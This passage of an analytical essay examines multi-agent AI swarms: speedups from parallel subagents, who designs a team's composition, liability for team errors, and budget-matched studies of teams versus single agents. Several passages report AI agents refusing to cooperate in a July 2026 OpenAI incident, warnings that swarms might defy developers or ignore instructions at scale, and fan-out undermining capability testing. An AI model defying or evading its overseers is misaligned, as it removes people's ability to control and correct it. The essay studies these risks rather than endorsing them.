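Speed can also determine whether a task can be done at all. If each of the thirty claims takes 20 minutes to check, one agent needs ten hours, while a team of ten needs one. A company that has to publish its investor update in two hours could use the team but not the single agent.

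AI research may be the most important example. A swarm's experiments on how to improve AI might make the next model more intelligent, though they don't make the agents in the swarm more intelligent. Brown doesn't expect swarms to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, but he didn't rule out a threefold speedup.

Part of the reason is that experiments take time, however many agents are waiting for the results. Suppose a round of research takes nine days: six to train a test model and three for work that agents can divide. With $\lambda = 0.5$, 100 agents would cut those three days to about seven hours, but the round would still take more than six days. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the time each round takes is crucial, because growth in AI capabilities can't head towards infinity at a finite date unless that time rapidly approaches zero.

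Researchers make very different assumptions about the value of extra labour. Under Ord's range, doubling the number of agents makes a task go 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Naam points out that Alan Chan and colleagues, in a 2026 paper, assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. These figures measure somewhat different things, but a forecaster who uses the second figure will give swarms a much larger role.

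Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. That estimate relies on data that aren't public, and it covers all uses of AI without separating out the contribution of fan-out.

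Defenders of the computation view can accept all of this. A faster chip would also get the investor update checked on time, and nobody would call the chip a new agent. But they can't then dismiss fan-out as unimportant because it is only computation. Forethought, a research organisation, warns about methods that improve a model's performance by using more computation than its training took, and expects better multi-agent scaling to extend them. Such methods make it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities, because a developer who tests a model with ten agents may not learn what a customer could do with 10,000.

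### From "only computation" to "no added agency"

Subagents have separate context windows, so they can reach different conclusions and pursue different subgoals. One may try to confirm a sales figure while another tries to refute it. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* notes that some agents refused to join the others in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. It seems odd to call a group one agent when some of its members refuse to cooperate with the rest.

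Defenders of this view might reply that a single model can also propose an answer, find a problem with it and revise it within one chain of reasoning. On their account, a lead agent that compares two conflicting reports does the same thing across several context windows.

But the comparison with a single model's reasoning doesn't hold when subagents act before anyone has compared their conclusions. A model that changes its mind while reasoning hasn't yet edited a file, whereas Cursor's planners repeatedly undid each other's edits. Ordinary parallel programs can also overwrite each other's files, which programmers treat as a bug rather than a conflict between agents. Unlike those programs, a subagent can notice the obstacle and look for another way to reach its subgoal. This gives it a limited kind of agency, even if the lead agent set the subgoal and the subagent runs for only an hour.

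Even if the instances agree about everything and are best described as one system, that system may not be harmless. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger compares a swarm to a colony of bees, which he says may be better viewed as "having one single mind". He also warns that a swarm might defy its developers, and compares agents tested without their usual guardrails to prisoners freed from handcuffs, who can cooperate more easily. If a model tends to ignore instructions that get in its way, a thousand copies may share that tendency and act on it in many places at once.

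The computation view is therefore a plausible way to count agents, but it doesn't measure how much agency the system has. A system that can try more approaches, act in more places and finish sooner is better at pursuing whatever goal it has. Drexler's services were supposed to use bounded resources for a bounded time, but fan-out makes it easy for a system to use far more resources for the same user request.

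The claim that nobody needs to design a composition also has a problem. In *AI: the swarm is here*, baronca argues that adding agents doesn't simply produce more of the same, because "Interaction changes the object". Cursor's experiment gives this some support. The redesigned swarm that Lin described did better than the old one with the same models and time budget, even though the old one made far more commits in one pair of runs.

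Models can also waste the computation they are given. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post, says that models in very large set-ups of this kind sometimes reach a false conclusion, such as that a task is impossible. A lead agent may also delegate badly, by giving overly specific instructions based on guesses or by assuming that a subagent has information it was never given.

Better models may fix this without human help. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* describes how its author expected that people would need to organise agents carefully, much as they would build a company, but concluded in October 2026 that AI can learn to do this itself. This weakens the case that human managers will design the teams, but it doesn't help the computation view much. If a model has to learn how to organise a team, and some ways work far better than others, then the team has a design, and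 the model may be responsible for much of it.

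## The view that the model designs the composition

When Claude uses subagents to check a draft investor update, its output determines how many to start, which claims each one gets and who sees the results. Another model might make different choices. If the designer of a team is whoever makes the decisions that define it, then the model is the designer.

The view that the model designs the composition is a claim about authorship, meaning whose choices gave the team its structure. Answerability is separate, and means who has to explain what the team did, put it right and pay for any damage. A furniture company is answerable for a chair that collapses even if a freelancer designed it. Similarly, a model could be the author of a team without being answerable for it.

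### Moonshot's self-designed organisation

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, makes the boldest claim of this kind about Agent Swarm, a feature it released in January 2026. The announcement describes an organisation with bosses, employees and divisions of labour that "isn't designed by humans. It designs itself." The idea came from an employee who wanted Kimi to collect information about stocks every day. She wrote a workflow in Python, with a rule for each situation, and at line 100 realised she was coding a multi-agent system by hand. Moonshot then asked why a model that could already use tools couldn't decide for itself when to work in parallel and what to delegate.

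Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* repeats the claim and adds that the system needs no predefined roles or hand-built workflows. It also reports that the maximum rose from 100 subagents to 300 with a newer model, Kimi K2.6.

These descriptions come from Moonshot, which sells the product. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Agent Swarm as better documented than most such products, but Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training. The figure of 300 comes from product material, and the survey treats it only as evidence of how Moonshot deploys the system.

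A large number of subagents also doesn't show who designed the team. In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, a user asks for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, and the swarm creates a searcher for each niche. (Moonshot's page lists 100 searchers in one place and 300 in another.) If there were 100, the number came from the user's request. The model made a more interesting decision in identifying the 100 niches.

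The roles agents invent are better evidence for the view. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran more than 20,000 tasks with teams of up to 256 agents. In one arrangement, the agents took turns in a fixed order. Each agent saw the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or sat the task out. Dochkina counted 5,006 different roles from eight agents. Some may be different names for much the same job, but no programmer would have listed them all in advance.

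Users sometimes hand over these decisions on purpose. In July 2026, Willison told Claude Code to use its own judgement to pick a cheaper model for each coding task and to run that model in a subagent. He wanted to use fewer Fable tokens, which were about to become more expensive.

### A test of authorship

You can test who designed a team by changing one party's choices, holding everything else fixed, and seeing how much of the team changes. Suppose Claude Code receives the investor update with thirty claims. Claude gives the twelve claims about sales to one subagent, the ten about contracts to a second that runs on a stronger model, and the eight about staff to a third. It also starts a fourth subagent to recheck any mismatches.

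To compare this team with others, list the decisions behind it, from the number of subagents to the lines of communication. Let $d(G, G')$ be the share of those decisions that differ between two teams. The influence of party $i$ is then

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}[d(G, G_i)] - \mathbb{E}[d(G, G_0)]$$

Here $G$ is a team from the original set-up, $G_i$ is a team formed after party $i$ has chosen differently, and $G_0$ is a team from a rerun with nothing changed. The formula subtracts the difference between identical runs because agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts, as Anthropic found with its Research feature. If identical runs differ in 20% of their decisions, and runs with a new system prompt differ from the original in 50%, the prompt's influence is 0.3.

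The change must not alter the task itself. A draft with thirty claims would get a different team from a draft with three, but only because it needs one. Similarly, a client who asks an architect for four bedrooms instead of two gets a different house without designing it.

A user can take over much of the design. Anthropic advises users who want parallel work to ask for it and to specify what each subagent should return. If this user had asked for one subagent per claim, the team would have grown from four to at least thirty. But the user asked only for a checked draft, and rewording that request would probably change little.

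Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* offers developers a sample system prompt instruction that tells the model to use few subagents, do small jobs itself, and not use subagents to check its own work. With this instruction, the lead agent probably wouldn't start the fourth subagent, and it might check the staff claims itself. But the instruction doesn't mention sales or contracts, so the lead agent would still have to decide how to group the claims.

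Newer models may also need less direction. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations don't show whether the models' teams changed.

Raising the limit on concurrent subagents from 20 to 40 wouldn't affect a team of four, but lowering it to two would force Claude to merge some of the jobs or run them in turn.

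Other harnesses control much more. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, the harness gives a subagent a new role, prompt and set of tools with each assignment, so an agent that was browsing the web may later become a reviewer. The harness also withholds the tool for submitting a report until every task has ended and every agent is idle, or until a waiting period runs out. It can then remove the tool again and send the lead agent back to work, for example if an audit finds two unverified claims. The lead agent still creates tasks, but the harness's developers designed much of the team.

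How readily a model delegates depends partly on its training. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* describes that model as starting fewer subagents by default, and Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 the same way. Opus 5 delegates more readily than the models before it. With the same draft, prompt and limits, Opus 4.8 might check all thirty claims itself in one context window.

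Differences between reruns with identical inputs are more informative about who designed the team than the effects of editing Claude's plan. If Claude groups the claims by source in one run and by page in the next, nobody outside the run chose either grouping. Editing the plan before the run could change almost every feature of the team, but that would be true whoever wrote the plan.

The five influences needn't add up to 1, because the effect of a limit or a prompt depends on the model.

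### Changing the lead model or the rules

Two experiments come close to parts of this test. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten lead models the same framework, tools and pool of subagent models. It made the lead models delegate by hiding part of the task from them and not letting them use tools or answer the task themselves.

Average scores across eight types of task ranged from 25.2 with Qwen3-30b to 50.5 with GPT-5.4. In one type of task, the subagents had to download about eleven files from a simulated website full of drafts and duplicates. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 79.5 as the lead model and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.5, although both could use the same subagents.

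These scores don't measure structure directly, since a lead model may score well because it combines results well. Combining results was the weakest skill overall when Gao and colleagues had a language model grade the runs. But they also measured how many subagents ran at once, which is a feature of the team itself. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397b ran far more in parallel than the other lead models, while Gemini 3 Flash ran a moderate number and saved the most time. Only the lead model had changed, so these differences support the view that the model designs much of the composition.

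Gao and colleagues also gave the lead model, GPT-5.4, advice drawn from earlier runs, including notes on what each subagent model did well. GPT-5.4's score on finding the causes of software failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4. The same advice helped four other lead models in 14 of 16 comparisons. Text in a prompt can therefore matter a lot, but it needn't come from a person, since language models wrote at least some of this advice by summarising the earlier runs.

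Dochkina's experiment varied the rules for working together. With eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, quality averaged 0.72 when they took turns and chose their own roles, and 0.64 when one agent assigned every role. It fell to 0.50 under the least restrictive rule, which had all the agents choose at once with only a record of past roles to guide them. This was partly because agents duplicated one another's roles.

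Dochkina's tests with 16 agents and stronger models allow a rough comparison between the effects of the coordination rule and the model. Replacing assigned roles with turn-taking raised quality by 0.09 to 0.11, depending on the model. Keeping turn-taking and switching from the weakest of the three models to the strongest raised it by 0.075. So a rule that a person chose mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Dochkina worked alone and used a language model to judge quality, and the scores are again weak evidence of how far the teams' structures differed.

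How much of the composition the model designs therefore depends on how much everyone else has left undecided. In Claude Code, where the user asks for a result and the limits are loose, the model probably has the largest share of the design. Its share is much smaller in ArcticSwarm.

### Choices that come from training

Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 changes the model's training, which Anthropic did, so the influence that the test assigns to the model may belong to its developer. Moonshot's account is open to the same objection. Moonshot credits AI with designing the organisation, but explains on the same page that researchers guided the model towards parallel work through the tasks they set, such as checking the weather in three cities at once, and rewarded it for working in parallel.

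This is a good objection to Moonshot's slogan, since the company's researchers designed the model's tendency to split broad searches among a team of subagents. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the model designs each team. When a user asked for more than 200 of the programmer Paul Graham's essays, the researchers hadn't decided which subagents would search for, download or classify them.

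A developer could test this view by training two models in the same way from different random starting points. If the models built different teams for the same draft, the developer's decisions couldn't explain the difference, because they were the same both times. If the teams matched closely, the developer would have a stronger claim to have designed them.

The programmer's role was changing before language models. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that programmers were turning from coders into creators of "software organisms". A coder writes every instruction and can inspect and correct each one. People can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it. Programmers have even less control in genetic programming, where simulated evolution produces a program and the machine in effect programs itself. Claude does something similar when it writes a workflow script,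 except that a person can read the script before it runs.

Matthias was most concerned with machines that go on learning while people use them, such as a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor. Claude's training doesn't continue while it checks a draft, so Anthropic can learn from tests that Opus 5 tends to delegate small jobs, and it has warned developers about this. A developer who knows this has more control than the lift's manufacturer had.

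### Designing a team without intending an agent

Defenders of the deliberate-assembly view can accept that the model designed the team, because a model can choose who checks which claims without intending to create an agent. As with Doubleword's audit team, Claude's plan doesn't call for a new entity with goals of its own.

But their view would be false if some other team became a goal-directed agent without any person or model intending it, and then the absence of such an intention would not be reassuring.

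In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general. AGI is a system that can perform any task that people routinely perform. They call their proposal the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single model.

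Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and an orchestrator combines the results into a report that none of them could produce alone. With enough agents of different kinds, and standard ways for them to find and instruct one another, the network's abilities might become general. They also argue that because the most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, demand will grow for cheaper specialists and for systems that coordinate them. They cite Drexler's services as a forerunner of the idea.

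The change could be gradual, or it could be sudden if a person or an automated process introduced a better orchestrator. The network might also not need a central orchestrator. Each lead agent could then design its own team without anyone designing the whole network. People might still take part, but only in narrow jobs that the network gave them.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice the change at first. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems across many fields that no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

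This is a hypothesis, and they offer no example of a network that has become general. They argued partly that single models were still patchy, and that most could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. In early 2026, METR's estimates for the best models were well above three hours, which makes it less likely that a network will become general before a single model does.

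Greater ability also doesn't give a group its own goals. The team that writes the financial report can do more than any of its members, but it has only the goal that the user gave it. Tomašev and colleagues draw on philosophical work about group agents, such as corporations, which may have beliefs and motives that differ from those of their members. They don't show that teams of AI agents have such beliefs and motives.

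### Who answers for the team

Suppose one of Claude's checkers misreads a contract, the company publishes a false figure, and an investor loses money. Anthropic could say that Claude chose the team, and the company could say that it only asked for a check. If calling Claude the designer settled who was responsible, both might avoid paying and the investor would get nothing, because Claude has no money.

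Matthias's argument shows why this is more than an excuse. He holds that it is fair to blame people only for what they could control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A manufacturer passes control to the user by describing in an operating manual how the machine will behave. If a candle burns down a house in ordinary use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. No manual can fully describe a machine that learns, so in some cases neither party has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. He thought society would have to face it because giving up such machines wasn't realistic.

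Some critics dismiss the gap as a false problem, and others think that new laws or technical tools can close it. Much depends on what a person must control to be responsible. If they must control the particular mistake, there may be nobody responsible for Claude's checker misreading the contract. If they only need to control whether to take a foreseeable risk, Anthropic had that control when it released the product, and so did the company that published the draft without checking it further.

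Matthias partly allows for this in a footnote, accepting that the lift's manufacturer may be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He later proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility in *From coder to creator* (2009). He also suggested that Stahl's concept of "quasi-responsibility" might be a way to handle the gap.

Another difficulty is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that no single contribution seems to justify the blame. Tomašev and colleagues list it as one reason accountability is hard to track in large multi-agent systems. The user, the employer, whoever wrote the system prompt and the people who trained the model might all have contributed to the false figure. The authorship test could help to find the cause. If the checker misread the contract because Claude's brief left out an amendment, the test would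 show that a different brief would have prevented the error, but not who should be liable for it.

Engineers sometimes use the same words for both questions. Moonshot froze its subagents during training and says that "all credit and responsibility" therefore belong to the orchestrator's decisions. Responsibility in this sense determines which part of the system the training should adjust, and has no bearing on whether Moonshot should compensate a customer.

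When one person acts for another, the law already separates the question of who chose an act from the question of who answers for it. Agency law calls the person who acts the agent and the person they act for the principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that this law also covers third parties, such as the investor, and sets out when a principal is liable for harm the agent causes. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing at work even if the employer did not choose the act.

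*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes how the legal scholar Lior applies this doctrine to AI. Lior favours strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, and accepts that an AI agent may have several principals, including its developer and the business that deploys it. They could be jointly liable, which would help with the problem of many hands because the investor might not have to prove how much each contributed.

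*Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that under agency law, an agent may appoint a subagent if it has reason to believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. A user who asks for a team of checkers has clearly consented, but one who has never heard of subagents and asks for a checked draft may not have consented to four of them. Claude Code's instruction to wait until the user asks for subagents would help here if the model follows it.

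The rule also depends on what the agent believes, and people disagree about whether an AI agent believes anything. *Governing AI Agents* concludes that agency law can help explain widespread delegation by AI but is unlikely to offer a complete solution. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes a wider "agency gap", because language models don't meet all of principal-agent theory's criteria for a normal agent. In that theory, a human agent responds to pay, reputation and the threat of a lawsuit, none of which gives Claude an obvious reason to write better briefs.

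If Anthropic or the company had to compensate the investor regardless of who designed the team, each would have a reason to test how Claude delegates and to keep records of its briefs. How far courts would hold them liable would vary by country. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* points out that most of these proposals rely on common law and leave out other legal systems, including the civil law used in most of Europe.

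## Whether a team can do what one agent cannot at equal cost

Who designed a team matters less if one agent could have done the same work for the same money. Fan-out would then be only a way to buy computation, and the roles and briefs would mainly affect how quickly the work was finished. But if some teams succeed where a single agent with the same resources fails, the way the team is organized contributes to the result, and so does whoever or whatever chose that organization.

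Many published comparisons, including Anthropic's test of its Research feature, don't show whether a team can do more than one agent with equal resources, because the team may have used more. A fair test gives the single agent the same resources as the team, but researchers disagree about what counts as the same.

### What to hold equal

Suppose five agents check the investor update in an hour and write 20,000 tokens each. To compare them with a single agent, a researcher could let it write 100,000 tokens, spend the same money, take the same total number of steps, or work for the same hour. The single agent would probably do worst with only an hour, because it can't check five claims at once. Matching the number of tokens written also favours the team, though less obviously. All five agents have to read the draft and the instructions, so the team reads more and costs more.

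*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a study can match between a team and a single agent: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools or checkers. No study can match all six, so under *PACE*, researchers choose which ones to match before they see the results. If a single agent did at least as well as the team and used no more of those resources, the team gained nothing from working together. A team's better result shows a gain only if the single agent had at least as much of each resource.

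The number of attempts matters because the simplest way to use five times as much compute on a question is to ask it five times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with data from Choi and colleagues on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A simple vote on five agents' initial answers was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% after the same agents debated one another.

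The debate also cost far more than the vote. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages from the second round on, the debate uses as many tokens as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers. Here $r$ is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If $r$ is 0.5, five agents that debate for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 independent answers, while the vote needs five.

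### Where a single agent does as well

PACE's audit of nine published studies suggests that this problem is common. Of 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat one answer from a single model, 53 showed no gain once that model could answer several times. Multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than these stronger baselines and others with matched budgets.

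When every agent receives the same prompt and has no tools, there is a theoretical reason to expect a team to do no better than a single agent using the same amount of compute. An agent's message can't contain any information about the answer that wasn't already in the prompt. The message may still help a model that reasons imperfectly, but so may letting that model reason for longer. The argument doesn't apply when the agents have read different files or run different experiments, because each then knows something the others don't.

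Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of multi-agent system equal budgets of thinking tokens for question answering. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports that the single agent came first or tied at every budget except the smallest. Tran and Kiela also argue that an agent that uses its context perfectly is at least as efficient with information as any team. Real agents use their context imperfectly, which is a large part of why people delegate long jobs, so the argument is much stronger for short questions than for work that fills a context window.

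In December 2025, Kim and colleagues proposed a rule for when to use a team. They had compared a single agent with four kinds of team, testing 260 configurations of nine models on six benchmarks. According to Yang and Shi, teams helped when the single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time, and hurt when it succeeded more often. In a further check, the rule correctly predicted whether a team would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

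That check favored the rule in some ways. It used only 20 tasks per combination, so each result was uncertain by about 20 percentage points, and it compared the single agent with the best of the four teams. The statistical effect behind the 45% figure also disappeared under a stricter correction. Kim and colleagues present the rule as a practical guide rather than a universal law.

A simple model in PACE shows how a threshold like this could arise. Suppose that in each round of discussion, a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$ and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the agents are right, that share changes by

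$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

which is positive only when $p$ is below $a/(a+b)$. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.1, the threshold is two thirds. A group that starts at 40% rises to 48% after one round, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%. Weak groups have more errors to fix and strong ones have more right answers to lose. But $a$ and $b$ depend on the models and the task, so there is no reason to expect 45% everywhere.

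Yang and Shi tested the rule on simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Their team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor, all running on the same model as the single agent. They ran about 7,950 conversations across six models. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so matching total tokens would mostly have penalised the team for reading the same material several times. Yang and Shi instead limited the number of tokens the team could write, based on how many the single agent had written.

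The team scored an average of 28 percentage points lower than the single agent (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). It lost in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic checks that the system was working, and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

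However, the team was badly equipped. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it. Their results also depended on which model played the customer. The team had tied with the single agent in one combination close to the 45% threshold, but it led by 10 points there when a different model played the customer. The experiment is good evidence against this team, but it couldn't show whether the benefit of a team falls as the single agent gets better.

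### Coding teams that cost three to seven times as much

Reconstructing a program gives a team much more work to divide than a customer-service conversation, which has one thread and in which only one agent can sensibly speak to the customer. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues at Cohere, 2026) tests teams on ProgramBench, which has 200 reconstruction tasks. In each task, the agents can run a program and read its documentation but can't see its code, and they have to write a new program that behaves the same way.

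On GPT-5.6 Sol, teams of a lead agent and four or five workers wrote better programs than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. Most teams were also slower. When the lead waited for its workers, the team took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as the single agent. This fits poorly with the idea that the main benefit of fan-out is speed.

Samway and colleagues deliberately didn't match budgets. They measured how much each team's score $R$ rose for every extra dollar of cost $C$:

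$$\eta = \frac{R_{\text{team}} - R_{\text{solo}}}{C_{\text{team}} - C_{\text{solo}}}$$

On ProgramBench, teams whose workers helped only with planning gained 3.8 points per extra $100, while teams whose workers helped at every stage gained 1.4. Both reached about the same score. Planning on this benchmark mostly means running the hidden program with different inputs to find out what it does, which several workers can do at once. On Commit0, a smaller benchmark that supplies the layout of the code, it was better to have workers write the code.

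The planners could also run on a much cheaper model. A team with a Sol lead and GPT-5.6 Luna planners achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of its extra cost. When Luna workers wrote the code instead, the team did worse than Sol alone. The workers' role mattered more than their number. Extra planners continued to help, but having more than four programmers or testers added little.

A developer can use these results to decide how to spend money on a team, but not whether a team is the best use of it. For the price of one team, the developer could have run three to seven single agents and kept the best program. Samway and colleagues didn't compare these two options in their main results. The agents can't see ProgramBench's tests, so they would need another way to pick the best program.

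### A game that 64 single agents never finished

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) did make this kind of comparison. In this Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley study, only a team completed one of the tasks. The main benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and what it learns on one level helps on the next. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

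The teams had no lead agent and no assigned roles. Each agent claimed an approach that no teammate had claimed, then posted its findings and evidence to a shared log. Park and colleagues prompted agents to adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and to keep some variation of their own even then. The researchers ran 64 single agents on each of 25 games, and 20 teams of each size. They counted a group of separate agents as successful if any of them finished the game.

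| | Three agents | Five agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Working separately | 1.4% solved | 2.2% solved |
| Working as a team | 4.6% solved | 8.0% solved |
| Separate agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

The teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but the extra tokens don't explain the whole gain. Matching a team of three by adding separate agents took 3.8 times as many tokens as the team used, and matching a team of five took 4.9 times as many.

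Most of the teams' advantage came from a few games. None of the 64 single agents finished the game LP85, while teams of five finished it in 65% of their runs. Park and colleagues then gave a single agent five times the usual number of actions, the same total as the team, and its success rate stayed at or below 10% on every level. When they instead divided one agent's usual allowance among five teammates, the team never got past the first level, because an agent needs enough actions to discover something before it has anything to share.

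A single agent might be able to finish LP85 even though none did in 64 attempts. If its true chance were 4.6%, about one set of 64 attempts in 20 would still contain no successes. At least one of five separate agents, each with that chance, would finish the game about 21% of the time. The teams did far better, so luck is a poor explanation for their results, but a larger number of separate agents might also have finished LP85.

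A better model might also finish LP85 alone. Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now does well on the benchmark. Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever finishes the game alone, but this doesn't mean that no single agent can.

The same study also examined how a team made progress on a packing problem, in which agents write a program that fits irregular tiles into the smallest possible box. Twenty teams of three and 60 single agents each had three hours, so both groups used the same total time. The best team filled an average of 94.5% of the box and the best single agent 88.3%. In the winning team, one agent saw that existing methods left gaps and proposed placing each tile where it would touch the most others. Its version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to search more thoroughly.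 A third agent then changed the method to count contact with the walls of the box as well.

A longer run didn't close the gap. With up to 72 hours, the best single agents reached 89.3% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% with Sonnet 4.6, while the best teams of four reached 92.2% and 91.0%. Each model had only two teams, however. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents produced a 1,957-byte program for recognising handwritten digits, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

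All these tasks gave the agents a reliable score while they worked. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where feedback was less reliable, a team of two beat one attempt but not two separate attempts. An agent that can't tell whether a teammate's idea is better may give up a good solution for a worse one. The teams also started slowly, and separate agents were ahead for about the first hour of the handwriting task.

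### Ten teams of ten, or one team of 100

A developer with 100 agents to run could put them all in one team, have each attempt the task separately, or split them into ten separate teams of ten and keep the best result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the third option in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. The advantage of this approach comes largely from the combination of the teams' average performance and chance variation in their results.

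Suppose agents earn scores on a task, and a program can grade every attempt. Single agents average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Teams of ten share what they learn and average 62, with the same spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of $N$ attempts is

$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $a_N$ measures how far above average the best of $N$ attempts tends to be. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. The expected results are then

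$$\text{best of 100 agents: } 50 + 10 \times 2.51 = 75.1$$

$$\text{best of ten teams: } 62 + 10 \times 1.54 = 77.4$$

Now suppose all 100 agents form one team, and that such teams average 68. This is the highest average of the three, but the developer gets only one attempt and so has no other result to choose from. The team might score 80 or 56, and its expected score is 68.

The better choice between single agents and small teams depends on the budget, even though the averages stay the same:

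| Agents in total | Expected best single agent | Expected best team of ten |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 65.4 | 62.0 |
| 20 | 68.7 | 67.6 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 87.1 |

With ten agents, forming a team means giving up nine solo attempts, and the team's higher average doesn't make up for the loss. With 1,000 agents, the choice is between 1,000 solo attempts and 100 team attempts. Both include some very lucky ones, so the teams' higher average can matter more. The same agents on the same task could therefore do worse as teams in a study with a small budget and better in one with a large budget.

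Wang and colleagues compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 automatically scored tasks, including formal proofs, engineering design and code for graphics chips. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and usually worked for 12 hours. The teams had no assigned roles or manager, but their members shared a forum for posting notes. Most tasks were attempted by about 100 single agents and ten teams. With 100 agents on each side, the best team beat the best single agent on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average across all 12. With ten agents on each side, the average advantage was 10%.

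| Task | Average agent | Best of 100 agents | Average team of ten | Best of ten teams |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Completing formal proofs | 3.5 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| Classifying nodes in a network | 52.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 62.0 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| Speeding up one step of a language model | 0.72 | 2.36 | 1.33 | 2.16 |

On the proofs, an average team did better than the best of 100 single agents. Teams gained almost nothing on the advertising task, where ten single agents already came close to the best score anyone reached. Teams lost to single agents on the last task because nearly every attempt failed, which left the agents little to share.

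On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried teams of 100 agents, one team of 100 scored lower than one team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Agents copied one another's best solutions, sometimes within minutes, which helps a small team but may cause a large one to settle on a single approach too soon. The evidence is thin because each team of 100 was run at most twice. Those teams also had thousands of forum posts, and the forum's index didn't show them all.

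In the Claude Opus 5.5 results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as reported by Understanding AI, smaller teams also matched 100 agents, but only when they had more time. Whether they used fewer agent-hours depends on how long they needed. A hundred agents working for two hours use 200 agent-hours, which ten agents reach after 20 hours. Comparing one team of 100 with one team of ten also leaves out running several teams of ten, which did best in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

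The method requires a way to identify the best result. Ten teams could check the investor update separately, but no program could grade their reports. The company would have to pay someone to compare them or add another agent, which might choose badly.

### Peers and lead agents

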